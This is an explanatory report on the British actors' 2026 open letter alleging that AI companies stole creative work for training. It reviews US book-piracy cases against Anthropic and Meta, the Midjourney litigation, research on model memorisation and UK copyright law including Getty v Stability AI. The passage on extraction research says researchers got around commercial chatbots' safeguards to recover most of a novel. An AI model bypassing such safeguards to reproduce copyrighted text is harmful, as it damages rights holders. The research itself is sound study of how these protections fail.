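# The charge that big tech took intellectual property to build AI, in the British actors' open letter of November 2026

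## What does the letter accuse big tech of?

On 30 November 2026 Equity, the British performers' union, released an open letter to Lisa Nandy, the UK Culture Secretary. The signatories include Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and Olivia Colman. They want the government to create "personality rights", which would let anyone stop malicious AI copies of their voice, likeness or movements. Much of the press focused on that demand. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026), for instance, introduces the letter as a call to stop deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound of real people.

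The signatories also accuse AI companies of stealing artistic work to build their models. Ministers, technology firms and the creative industries had been arguing over that practice for years and had still not reached a settlement by November 2026.

### Who signed

Depending on the report, about 25, 5,000 or 6,000 people signed. The figures differ because reporters were counting different things.

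The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) lists 25 signatories. Eleven of them hold office in the union, including general secretary Paul W Fleming, president Lynda Rooke, and trustees Dench, Adrian Lester and Imelda Staunton. The other fourteen, including McKellen and Winslet, are listed without titles. The Guardian's count of "more than two dozen" signatories, cited in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), presumably refers to this list.

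The larger numbers come from a petition. Equity had posted the same text as *Protect Performers* on Megaphone UK, a site for union campaigns, where it had ten signatures on the afternoon of 19 November and 5,000 by the morning of the 25th. Equity then referred to more than 5,000 members, and The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) also described the 5,000 as members. The petition stayed open, and by the evening of 30 November Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes*, put the total above 6,000 people.

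Calling all 5,000 signatories "members" may be slightly too strong, since the letter opens in the name of "members and supporters" and Equity invites the public to sign. But the count rose from 500 to 1,000 in under fifteen minutes on 23 November, which looks like the result of a mailing to members, so most signatories probably belong to the union. They would make up about a tenth of its membership, which was 50,000 in mid-2025 according to *Equity's Paul W Fleming*, Rodgers's interview for the political magazine The House.

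### The sentence about theft

The accusation takes up the second of the letter's six short paragraphs. The signatories write that AI companies have engaged in "the industrial-scale theft of artistic works to train ...", and did so "with complete disregard for longstanding UK copyright laws". They say these laws protect jobs, incomes and investment in the creative industries.

The third paragraph turns to digital replicas as a "new threat" from the same models, and the letter does not return to training. The accusation explains how that threat arose: companies took the work and used it to build models that can now imitate the people who made it. Everything the signatories ask for concerns the imitation. They do not ask for payment, disclosure of what the companies used, or enforcement of copyright law against the companies.

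The signatories also offer no evidence. They name no company or AI model, and they cite no stolen work, court case or figure to support "industrial-scale". They refer only to "AI companies" and never use the term "big tech". Few readers would expect footnotes in an open letter with a celebrity list, so the lack of evidence is little guide to whether the charge is true, but anyone who wants to test it has to look elsewhere for the facts.

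The sentence also combines the factual claim that AI companies copied very large numbers of artistic works without permission with the legal claim that this copying broke UK copyright law. "Complete disregard" adds a claim about attitude, that the companies knew the rules or did not care what they were. A reader can accept the factual claim and still doubt the legal one. Lawyers would normally call unlawful copying "infringement" rather than "theft", because the owner of a copied film still has the film.

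The letter does not list the works it says were taken. According to Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools and is relaying The Guardian's account, the charge concerns creative work such as song lyrics, novels and TV shows that ended up in chatbots and video generators. If this is right, novelists and songwriters made much of the allegedly stolen material, and the actors are speaking partly for other trades.

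### "Helping themselves"

TechRadar's *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action* appeared in search results under a different headline, in which the open letter accuses big tech companies of "helping themselves to intellectual property".

The headline's wording about intellectual property comes from a note on the Megaphone UK petition page, not from the letter itself. In the note, which sits below the signature line under the question "Why is this important?", the petition's organisers complain of tech companies "helping themselves to the intellectual property and personal data of the creative workforce" without proper consent, transparency or payment. The headline shortened the phrase and attributed it to the letter. The mistake is easy to make because the note is also the preview text that appears when somebody shares a link to the petition.

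People who signed on the petition page could see the note. McKellen and Winslet signed the letter, but that doesn't necessarily mean they endorsed the note too.

The note is also broader than the letter. It covers personal data and the GDPR, the data protection law that governs the use of information about identifiable people. It blames poor enforcement of existing law, which the letter doesn't mention. It describes the intellectual property as belonging to "the creative workforce", while the letter refers only to "artistic works". This difference matters to actors, who often don't own the films they appear in.

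### Training, copyright and copies of people

Training is the process that turns a blank AI model into a useful one. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer gathers text, images, sound or video and runs it through the model piece by piece, while software adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. With text, the model usually predicts the next word. With pictures and video, it often predicts what an image or frame looked like before the developer added random noise. After enough adjustments, the model can produce new text or footage of the same general kind. The developer normally has to copy the material before training on it, which is why copyright law is relevant.

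Copyright lets the author, producer or later owner of a work control copying and certain other uses of it. In the UK it arises automatically, without registration, and the main statute is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (the 1988 Act). It protects a particular script, song or recording but not the idea or style behind it. An episode of a television drama contains several protected works, such as the script, the music and the filmed recording, and each may have a different owner. Copying a substantial part of a protected work requires a licence (permission on agreed terms, usually for payment) unless the Act provides an exception. Acting in a film does not make someone its author, but performers have a separate set of legal rights over recordings of their performances.

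Copying a person is different from copying a work. A digital replica is a synthetic reproduction of a real person's voice, face or likeness. A developer that downloads a thousand films to train a video generator has copied works, but it hasn't replicated anyone if the generator never produces a recognisable actor. A company that trains a voice model on recordings of an impressionist, so that it sounds just like a famous actor, has imitated that actor without copying any of their films. A complaint can rest on resemblance, as it did in a 2024 dispute over Sky, a chatbot voice released by OpenAI. The A.V. Club recalls that Sky sounded a lot like Scarlett Johansson's voice in the film *Her*. Johansson had earlier refused to lend the company her voice, and OpenAI withdrew Sky after her lawyers got in touch.

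The two acts often go together, because an obvious way to imitate an actor is to feed a model recordings of that actor. John Enser, a copyright lawyer at CMS quoted by Inquisitr, thinks that someone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has "probably infringed someone's IP rights". That "someone" may be a film studio that holds the rights in the performance. But Enser says UK performers have "no direct protections" against the replica itself. The letter's demand is about this gap, while its accusation of theft is about the copying of works, on which there is already a good deal of law.

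### How Equity came to speak of theft

The vocabulary is the union's own and predates the letter by several years. In 2022 Equity launched a campaign called Stop AI Stealing the Show. The title already referred to stealing, but the union was then worried mostly about synthetic performers replacing human ones, for example in audiobooks and digital avatars. Variety reported a survey of 430 members in which 93% of the audio artists said AI threatened their chances of work. Of those who had done AI jobs, 79% said they had signed contracts without fully understanding their rights.

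Equity argued at the time that there was a gap in the law, because performers' rights protect recordings and copies of recordings, whereas AI "reproduces performances without generating a 'recording' or a 'copy'". Its campaign report, *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2023), therefore asked policymakers to modernise copyright law. The law firm Lewis Silkin agreed in a briefing, *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers as part of its campaign* (2023), that copyright might give performers no clear recourse, and suggested data protection law as another route.

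By 2025 Equity was saying that the law was clear and that AI companies had broken it. This is compatible with its earlier position, which was about finished imitations that may contain no piece of any recording. The 2025 claim was about the recordings and other works that developers copy to train AI. Unions did separate the two issues in their formal demands. *AI for Creative Workers* (2025), from the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, made opt-in consent for AI training and "new likeness rights" separate proposals. Equity's conference that year backed personality rights and also, the Morning Star reported, resolved to fight a "text and data mining exception", a rule that would let developers copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission.

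That exception intensified the dispute. The government had proposed letting developers use any work unless its owner had opted out in advance, though ministers later withdrew the plan. Fleming gave the fullest version of the union's reasoning in his mid-2025 interview with Rodgers. He said that anyone who wants to use creative work can get permission, but "nobody is using" that path. Yet the AI models exist, so he concluded, "They have broken the law. They have stolen our members' work."

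This argument is better than name-calling, but it has gaps. It relies on the lack of licences to show that work was taken, and Fleming acknowledged that companies in Europe had obtained "only a handful". It also holds only if each use needed permission under UK law, which depends on where the copying took place and who held the rights. Elsewhere in the interview, Fleming was more cautious and described performers' work as "probably illegally stolen", but the campaign material omitted "probably".

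The phrase "industrial scale" also appeared in 2025. When Equity wrote to broadcasters and producers that year about the use of performances in AI training, its official Liam Budd spoke of "industrial scale theft of our members' data". In September Fleming opened an article with the phrase in the Morning Star, a left-wing daily, timed for the TUC's annual congress. *This isn't innovation, it's exploitation* describes "the industrial-scale theft of performers' and creatives' work" and calls "training material" a euphemism for unauthorised use. Fleming argues that the opt-out "would essentially legalise this theft". This assumes that the use is already illegal, but ministers might equally want an exception because they find the present law unclear. He demands transparency, consent and remuneration, the same three things listed as missing in the 2026 petition note.

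Fleming's article, like the later letter, names no AI company and no collection of training data. Its examples are mostly of imitation: dead actors recreated digitally without permission, singers' voices on songs they never sang, and voice artists who hear themselves in train announcements they didn't know about. He treats all of these as one theft of "their likenesses, their voices, their performances". After film and television members voted almost unanimously that they were prepared to take industrial action, he still grouped work with likeness, telling The Stage in *On the brink* that tech companies were "stealing their work or likeness" to train models.

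The letter of November 2026 is more precise than the earlier statements. It applies the word "theft" to works and treats replicas as a separate, newer danger. Some of the coverage blurred this distinction, such as The A.V. Club's headline about "AI thievery of their likenesses", which is not what the signatories called theft. Budd had also said "our members' data" and Fleming "our members' work", but the letter refers only to "artistic works", which could include a novelist's book or a studio's film. That makes the accusation easier to defend, because it can be true even if the actors who signed the letter own none of what the companies took.

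## What creative work have AI companies used, and how is it known?

The UK government accepts the factual part of the accusation in general terms. In March 2026 ministers gave Parliament the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which a 2025 Act had required them to write. In it they state that creators' work "is widely used to train AI models", and that developers often train generative models on billions of copyright works.

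A novelist or an actor can't learn from this which company used which work. The government relied on consultation responses, meetings and technical working groups, and it doesn't describe inspecting any developer's data. The details about specific companies and works come mostly from American lawsuits, where judges can force companies to hand over documents. Some of the rest comes from journalists who looked inside datasets and researchers who tested finished models.

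### How a work gets into a model

The most detailed account of the process comes from a lawsuit about books. In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what the company did with their work. Film and music go through broadly similar stages in different file formats.

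To obtain creative work, AI developers often use a web crawler, a program that visits pages one after another and saves what it finds. Many instead download a collection that someone else has assembled. The non-profit Common Crawl, for example, hosts copies of an enormous number of web pages. LAION, a collection for training image models, holds only captions and links, so the developer has to fetch the pictures itself. Developers can also buy printed books and scan them, or obtain material under a licence. In each case the developer makes or receives its first copy on its own machines, and whoever assembled a ready-made collection has usually made an earlier one.

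Next comes storage. Anthropic put its books into a central library and meant to keep them for good, including those it had decided not to train on. Engineers then selected books from the library, and Alsup described four kinds of further copy for each book they chose:

1. The engineers made a working copy for the training set.
2. Software removed page numbers, headers and repeated text, which produced a cleaned copy.
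3. Software turned the cleaned text into tokens, which are short strings of characters represented by numbers. The training process then copied this version over and over.
4. The finished model may itself hold a compressed copy of the book in its weights.

Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate how many copies it had made in total.

The fourth kind is disputed. The authors argued that the weights contained their books, and Alsup assumed this was true without deciding it. Google told the UK government that generative models are not databases and store only "learned relationships" between tokens. Before training an image model, software often reduces each picture to a compact numerical description of its shapes and textures, and people also disagree about whether that description is still a copy. But there is little doubt that a developer normally copies a whole book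 several times before training a model on it.

### Books

Anthropic first used pirated books and later switched to buying them. In early 2021 its cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library", or site that offers books and other media for free download regardless of copyright. In July 2022 the company added at least two million from another such site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Anthropic knew all of this material was pirated. He wrote that it could have bought books but "preferred to steal them". His finding gives the actors' word some support, at least for this company and these downloads.

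The total of more than seven million copies includes some titles more than once. Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, for example, was in all three collections. Anthropic trained on various subsets of the library, never on all of it, but at least one book by each of the three authors went through every stage.

The actors' letter's phrase "complete disregard" for copyright fits the early downloads better than what came later. For legal reasons, Anthropic became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, and in 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find another source. It bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. But it kept the pirated files and let its licensing talks with publishers lapse.

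Meta's record looks similar. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California made findings about the training data for Llama, Meta's family of language models. About two-thirds of the data for the first two versions came from Common Crawl, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia and Books3. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to see whether its books were worth having. It planned to seek licences if they were, but failed to get them. In spring 2023, after staff escalated the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the pirated copies. It added Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries, in early 2024.

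Judge Vince Chhabria counted at least 666 downloaded copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued, among them the comedian Sarah Silverman and the playwright and screenwriter David Henry Hwang. Most of the works are novels, but some are plays.

#### What the judges decided

Both companies relied on fair use, an American defence that permits some unlicensed copying and is broader than any counterpart in British law. To decide whether it applies, a judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

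Both companies won on training, in rulings two days apart in June 2025, but the judges disagreed about why, among other things. Alsup thought that training a model on books so it can write new text was a highly "transformative" use of them, and that the resulting competition was no different from the competition created by teaching schoolchildren to write. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. He did not excuse its pirated library, because the company had built it to keep permanently for any purpose that might come up.

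Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because teaching children to write doesn't create a product that lets one person turn out countless competing works in very little time. He thought that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model's output could flood the market for the works it was trained on. He ruled for Meta only because these authors had brought no evidence of that harm. He was more lenient than Alsup about the downloading. He judged it by its ultimate purpose, training, whereas Alsup treated the library as a separate use.

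Neither ruling settles much about whether AI training is lawful in general. Chhabria's covers only the thirteen authors in the case, and he stressed that he had not found Meta's conduct lawful. But both cases provide very strong evidence of what the companies used. Meta did not dispute that it had copied the authors' books without permission, and argued only that it was entitled to do so.

#### The settlement and the cases still open

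Alsup's finding on piracy left Anthropic facing a possible trial over damages, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), it pays about $3,000 a book and covers more than 482,000 books, about 91% of which authors or publishers had claimed. The administrators of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November, just before Equity published its letter.

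The payment compensates authors and publishers for the pirated copies, not for training, which Alsup had already ruled was fair use. The list of books doesn't show how many Anthropic copied. It is much shorter than seven million, partly because that figure includes duplicates and partly because the list covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office, a step that many British authors never take.

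The thirteen authors suing Meta asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The only claim left in their case is about distribution. Meta downloaded the shadow libraries with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users normally upload pieces of a file to one another while they download it. Meta now argues that any uploading was an inherent part of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

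More facts may emerge from this dispute. In October a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved certain downloads and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that was deleted in July 2023. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), an entry in a running record of AI copyright cases, summarises the order. Later that month Chhabria took over three more suits by authors against the company, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

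OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also admitted in litigation that it used books from shadow libraries, Van der Sar reports. Authors and news publishers are suing it together in another federal court, and by late October both sides were waiting for a ruling on fair use. Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators, asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). They evidently think a ruling about text would affect them too.

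### Film and television

There is less evidence for screen work, and how much there is depends on what counts as "using" a film. A company can take the dialogue as text, still images, or the footage with its sound. An actor's performance is really only in the footage, although stills show the actor's face.

Dialogue is the best documented of these. In November 2024 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and others had trained AI on a dataset of subtitles containing dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Earlier that year the news site Proof News had found the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos in another dataset, which several of the same companies had used. Both datasets belonged to the Pile, a large collection of datasets that also included Books3. Subtitles give developers a plentiful source of conversation. The datasets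 are evidence that companies trained on screenwriters' lines, but they contain nothing of how actors delivered those lines.

The 2024 reporting on video footage relied on leaks. The technology site 404 Media published a Runway spreadsheet that listed YouTube channels, including those of major studios, along with some pirate sites. It also published internal messages in which Nvidia staff discussed collecting a human lifetime's worth of video every day. These documents are good evidence of what employees gathered or wanted to gather, but they don't establish which clips were used to train a finished model.

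#### The studios' lawsuits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. Their case against Midjourney begins with the images its models produce, including recognisable pictures of Bart Simpson and Darth Vader.

Midjourney's output is strong evidence that it trained on images of the studios' characters, because a model could hardly draw Darth Vader without pictures of him in its training data. The output is weaker evidence that Midjourney trained on the studios' films, because those pictures could have been posters, toy photographs or fan art from the web rather than frames from *Star Wars*.

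Midjourney argues that training on images of copyrighted characters is fair use, according to Syzov (2026), in *Midjourney*, a report for a Ukrainian technology site. This defence doesn't depend on denying that it used the images. In July the company asked the court to make the studios disclose more about their own use of AI, a request also covered by Moon (2026), in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*. It hopes to show that training on unlicensed material is customary in the industry, even among the studios. The studios' lawyer dismissed an earlier version of the request as a fishing expedition.

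The studios' case against Midjourney may eventually replace guesswork about which films it used with direct evidence. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The lawyers should then be able to search the data for their clients' films. The two sides are still arguing over which claims can proceed. In August the studios were defending their claim that Midjourney intentionally promoted infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

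The most direct allegation about film footage against one of the largest technology companies comes from an adult-film studio, which accuses Meta of downloading its films to train generative AI. Meta has suggested that individuals downloaded them for private viewing. Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in June 2026 because the allegations were enough to infer a "coordinated effort" by Meta to gather data. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Meta did with the films.

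Developers of video generators very likely trained on some professional film and television, given the leaks and what their models can produce. But no court has yet made findings about film footage comparable to those about books in the Anthropic and Meta cases, so actors can find proved examples much more easily among books than among their own work.

### Music and lyrics

Suno, which makes a song generator, acknowledged in its 2024 response to a lawsuit by record companies that its training data included essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet. It said that training on these files was fair use.

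The evidence that AI companies used song lyrics comes from a chatbot's output. The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich. According to the UK government, the regional court held that lyrics produced by a model were evidence that it had memorised them. Music publishers have also sued Anthropic over lyrics in the United States.

### What memorisation can prove

A model memorises training material when it retains it closely enough to reproduce passages or images from it. Developers usually try to avoid memorisation because they want a model that can handle new material. It tends to happen when the same thing appears many times in the training data. Even after a developer removes identical files, a famous cartoon character may still appear in thousands of different pictures, and the model may learn to draw that character accurately.

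Outsiders can use memorisation as evidence, since a model that recites long stretches of a novel must have had the text in its training data. Memorisation is also relevant to whether a model's weights count as a copy, which matters in British law.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues used 200 books from Books3 to measure how much 14 models with public weights had memorized. They went through each book a short passage at a time, giving the model the start of the passage and calculating the probability that it would continue with the exact words of the original.

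The models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was more likely than not to reproduce 50-token excerpts exactly from about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, was 0.13%.

Kadrey is the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta, where tests gave similar results. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got the model most prone to repetition to produce 50 tokens in 60% of tests. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. Yet all the plaintiffs' books were in the datasets Meta had downloaded. A failed memorisation test is therefore very weak evidence that a company didn't use a work. A successful test is good evidence of use, but it doesn't show where the company got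 its copy, since long quotations from *Harry Potter*, for example, are all over the web.

Commercial chatbots have extra safeguards against reciting their training data. In the Bartz case, the authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup noted that filtering software stood between the model and the public. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) later tested how well such protections worked by trying to recover books from four commercial models released in 2025. It measured how much of each book the models reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks.

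Researchers recovered about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models but not the other two. An ordinary user is unlikely to read a novel this way, but the result shows that a model can contain most of a book even when its normal answers give no sign of it.

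### What stays hidden

Companies have been reluctant to show what they trained on, even in court. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet of the data it had used for various models, then took it back, and the two sides argued over whether the authors could use it. Alsup held such gaps in the record against the company. Van der Sar reports that Meta admitted in early 2025 that it had held back relevant documents until after the deadline for producing them. Midjourney's training data will go to storage that the studios' lawyers control, so the public may never see it.

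Some of the licences that companies did obtain are also secret. According to PayAuthors, the court's October order about Meta's downloads required the authors to destroy unredacted copies, received by mistake, of a licence between Meta and the broadcaster Fox Corporation. An outsider who finds a Fox programme in Meta's data could easily mistake a licensed use for an unlicensed one.

The evidence is also old by industry standards. The proven downloads by Anthropic and Meta took place between 2021 and 2024, and companies have released many models since. They may have replaced pirated material with licensed or purchased copies, or added much more pirated material, and developers in the UK have no general duty to disclose which.

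Authors can look up their books in a list on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. No AI company has published a similar list for film or television footage, so actors usually can't check whether a model was trained on a particular performance.

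## Does training on copyrighted work without permission break UK law?

A company very probably infringes copyright if it copies unlicensed films, books or songs in the UK to train a commercial AI model. But Getty Images v Stability AI, the British case that came closest to testing this, ended without a ruling on it because Getty couldn't show that anyone had trained the model in the UK. Developers do most of their training in other countries, where UK copyright law doesn't apply. The actors' claim about "longstanding UK copyright laws" therefore depends more on where the companies did their copying than on what those laws forbid.

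### What counts as copying

Section 16 of the 1988 Act gives a copyright owner, among other rights, the exclusive right to copy the work in the United Kingdom. Anyone else who copies the whole work, or "any substantial part" of it, needs a licence or an exception. The owner doesn't have to prove that the copier sold or published anything, or knew that the copying was unlawful.

Section 17 defines copying broadly. It includes storing a work electronically in any medium, and making copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. This covers the download, the cleaned version and the working copies that a developer makes before and during training, even if nobody at the company ever watched the film.

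The "substantial part" test rarely matters for training, since developers usually copy whole works. It matters more when a model's output resembles part of a work. Judges then consider the importance of the copied material as well as the amount. In 2016 the High Court held that eight-second clips of cricket broadcasts could be substantial parts, because most of them showed highlights such as wickets.

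Whether a copy was pirated or bought also matters much less in UK law than in the United States, where pirated copies cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Someone who buys a DVD owns the disc but gets no general permission to copy the drama on it. An American judge approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, but in the UK that scanning would have needed a licence or a copyright exception.

### The exceptions a developer might use

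Unlike the open-ended American defence of fair use, the 1988 Act lists particular purposes for which work can be copied without permission, such as quotation, criticism, news reporting and parody. A developer that copies a broadcaster's entire back catalogue is doing none of these. Two other exceptions look more promising for AI developers.

Section 28A permits some temporary copies. The copy must be transient or incidental, be an essential part of a technological process, and have no independent economic significance. Its sole purpose must be to enable either a transmission between third parties or a lawful use of the work. People rely on this exception whenever they browse the web, because a browser has to copy a page to display it.

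Training involves some fleeting copies of this kind. Stability AI, for example, briefly loaded pictures into the memory of its graphics chips at each step of training its image generator. But it had already downloaded every picture to Amazon's cloud storage, and a stored collection that engineers use repeatedly is hardly transient. A developer that streamed films from the web straight into the chips and kept nothing would have a better argument. It would still have to show that the training was a "lawful use", which is itself in dispute, and that copies used to build a valuable product had no economic significance of their own.

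Section 29A is the UK's text and data mining exception. Since 2014 it has allowed a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis, as long as the sole purpose is non-commercial research. A contract can't take this right away. A university linguist could use it to study how dialogue in television dramas has changed since the 1970s. The exception doesn't cover a company training a model for sale, or anyone copying films from a pirate site, since downloading from one doesn't count as lawful access.

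Some projects mix academic and commercial work. Stable Diffusion, Stability's image generator, grew out of academic research in Germany, and the company gave two of the researchers access to its computing power. If a British university worked with a company in this way, a judge would have to decide whether the research had a solely non-commercial purpose. The exception also stops researchers from passing their copies of the works to anyone else without permission. It is less clear whether it would stop them from handing over the finished model, since that depends on whether a model is itself a copy.

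### Why location matters

American law governs a copy made in a Californian data centre, even if the drama is British and the developer has an office in London. The UK government acknowledged in its March 2026 report that companies often train models in the countries with the most flexible copyright laws. It named the United States, the EU and Japan as places where training on publicly available works is lawful, or arguably lawful, under certain conditions.

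British copyright owners still have rights abroad, because most countries protect foreign works under international treaties. A British producer can therefore sue an American developer in the United States. English courts can sometimes apply foreign copyright law too. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that Lucasfilm could sue an English prop-maker in England for infringing its American copyright in the Stormtrooper helmets from *Star Wars*. But a developer sued under American law can use American defences, including fair use.

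Even if a developer trains its model abroad, an engineer who downloads a dataset of films to a laptop in London has copied those films in the UK. The copyright owner has to prove that this happened, though, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty licenses photographs and video to newspapers, broadcasters and advertisers. Stability AI is an English company, and its Stable Diffusion models generate images from written descriptions. In January 2023, Getty complained that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures from the web to train the models. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard the case in the High Court in June 2025 and gave judgment on 4 November in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

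Getty began with a long list of claims:

- Stability had infringed copyright by copying Getty's pictures for training.
- Some of Stable Diffusion's output reproduced those pictures.
- Stability had infringed Getty's database right, a separate right that protects investment in assembling a collection.
- The model was an "infringing copy", which Stability had imported into the UK and distributed.
- The model generated imitations of Getty's watermarks, which infringed its trade marks and misled the public.

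#### Why Getty dropped the training claim

Stability accepted that it had used at least some of Getty's copyright works, which it had stored and processed on a cluster of Amazon computers. But shortly before closing submissions, Getty acknowledged that there was no evidence of any training in the UK and abandoned the claim.

Getty also dropped its claim about output. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, so Getty already had most of what it could have won. Getty dropped the database claim too, because it depended on the other two.

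In a second ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith formally dismissed the abandoned claims. She wanted her order to explain that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions and then dropped them, so that nobody would suggest the court had ruled on them. People who cite the case as a decision that AI training is legal in Britain are making that mistake. The law firm Wiggin, in *High Court grants permission to appeal in Getty Images v Stability AI*, calls the legality of training a "crucial question" that the judgment left unaddressed.

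#### Why the model was not an "infringing copy"

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means importing, possessing or dealing in an infringing copy rather than making one. Without rules against this, a pirate could avoid liability by pressing DVDs in a country with weak copyright law and shipping them to Britain. The 1988 Act therefore treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have been an infringement. The importer or dealer is liable only if they know, or have reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy.

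Getty applied this rule to model weights. To make the weights, Stability had to copy Getty's pictures and run them through the model over and over. Getty argued that doing this in London would have infringed copyright, so the weights became an infringing copy when people downloaded them into the UK.

Stability replied that an "article" has to be a physical object. Smith disagreed. In 1988 people stored electronic copies on objects such as floppy disks, but judges normally interpret a statute in light of later technology, and she saw no reason to exclude copies in the cloud. Otherwise, copyright owners would lose protection simply because trade had moved online.

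Stability won the case on its other argument, that an article can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point. Both sides relied on a 2004 decision, Sony v Ball, about a memory chip that held a copy of Sony's data for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case ruled that the chip was an infringing copy only while the data was in it. Smith concluded that an article doesn't have to keep its copy, but must have held one at some time. In her view Stable Diffusion never had, because its weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

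The evidence about file sizes helped Stability. One of the training datasets takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded. The weights of some early versions of the model fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file, which is about 64,000 times smaller, so the file couldn't hold all the pictures.

Getty warned that a company could get round copyright by copying works abroad and importing the results. Smith answered that Parliament had legislated against copies, and she didn't think it had meant to cover everything made with the help of an infringement. Her reading fits the words "infringing copy" well, but it leaves open the route Getty described. A developer can copy a British film overseas and offer the resulting model in Britain, and the film's owner has no claim under these rules unless the model has held a copy.

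The size comparison also can't rule out that a model has stored a few of its training images. The experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on, but Getty didn't allege that the weights contained any of its pictures, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised one. Another claimant might do better, because researchers have since recovered almost the whole of a *Harry Potter* novel from a commercial chatbot. It would be hard to say that such a model had never stored the book, so under Smith's test the model could be an infringing copy.

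#### What Stability knew

In case a higher court disagreed with her about the law, Smith also made findings about what Stability knew. In an internal chat in June 2022, participants including its founder, Emad Mostaque, expected "a ton of noise" from people about unpaid use of their work, whether or not the company turned out to be legally in the clear. In February 2023 an employee wrote that every model then in staging and development was "not releasable" because of problems including copyright. Smith found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that its training data had been scraped without the owners' consent.

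This is evidence for the actors' phrase "complete disregard", because it shows that Stability expected the objection and used the pictures anyway. But people discussing a possible legal fight were taking copyright into account, and Stability may have thought it would win. Smith rejected Getty's allegation of "blatant and widespread" infringement in the UK and refused to award additional damages.

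#### What Getty won on trade marks

Getty and its sister site iStock put a translucent watermark on every picture until a customer licenses it. Stable Diffusion was trained on so many watermarked pictures that it sometimes generated distorted versions of the watermarks on new images. Customers rely on a trade mark to identify who supplied something, so a false one can mislead them even if the picture is entirely new.

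Smith found infringement where version 1 of the model had generated iStock watermarks for people using it through Stability's own online services, and where version 2 had generated Getty Images watermarks. She relied on a handful of examples and said it was impossible to know how often this had happened to real users. There was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark with the later models in the case. She also rejected the claim that the watermarks had damaged Getty's reputation.

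The judge called her findings for Getty "both historic and extremely limited in scope". They offer little to a film producer unless a video generator puts the producer's logo on its clips.

The litigation was also expensive. Hersey (2025) reports in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* that each side had spent more than £7 million by December 2025, and that Smith considered Stability the overall winner so far. Few individual writers or performers could afford to bring a case like this.

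#### The appeal

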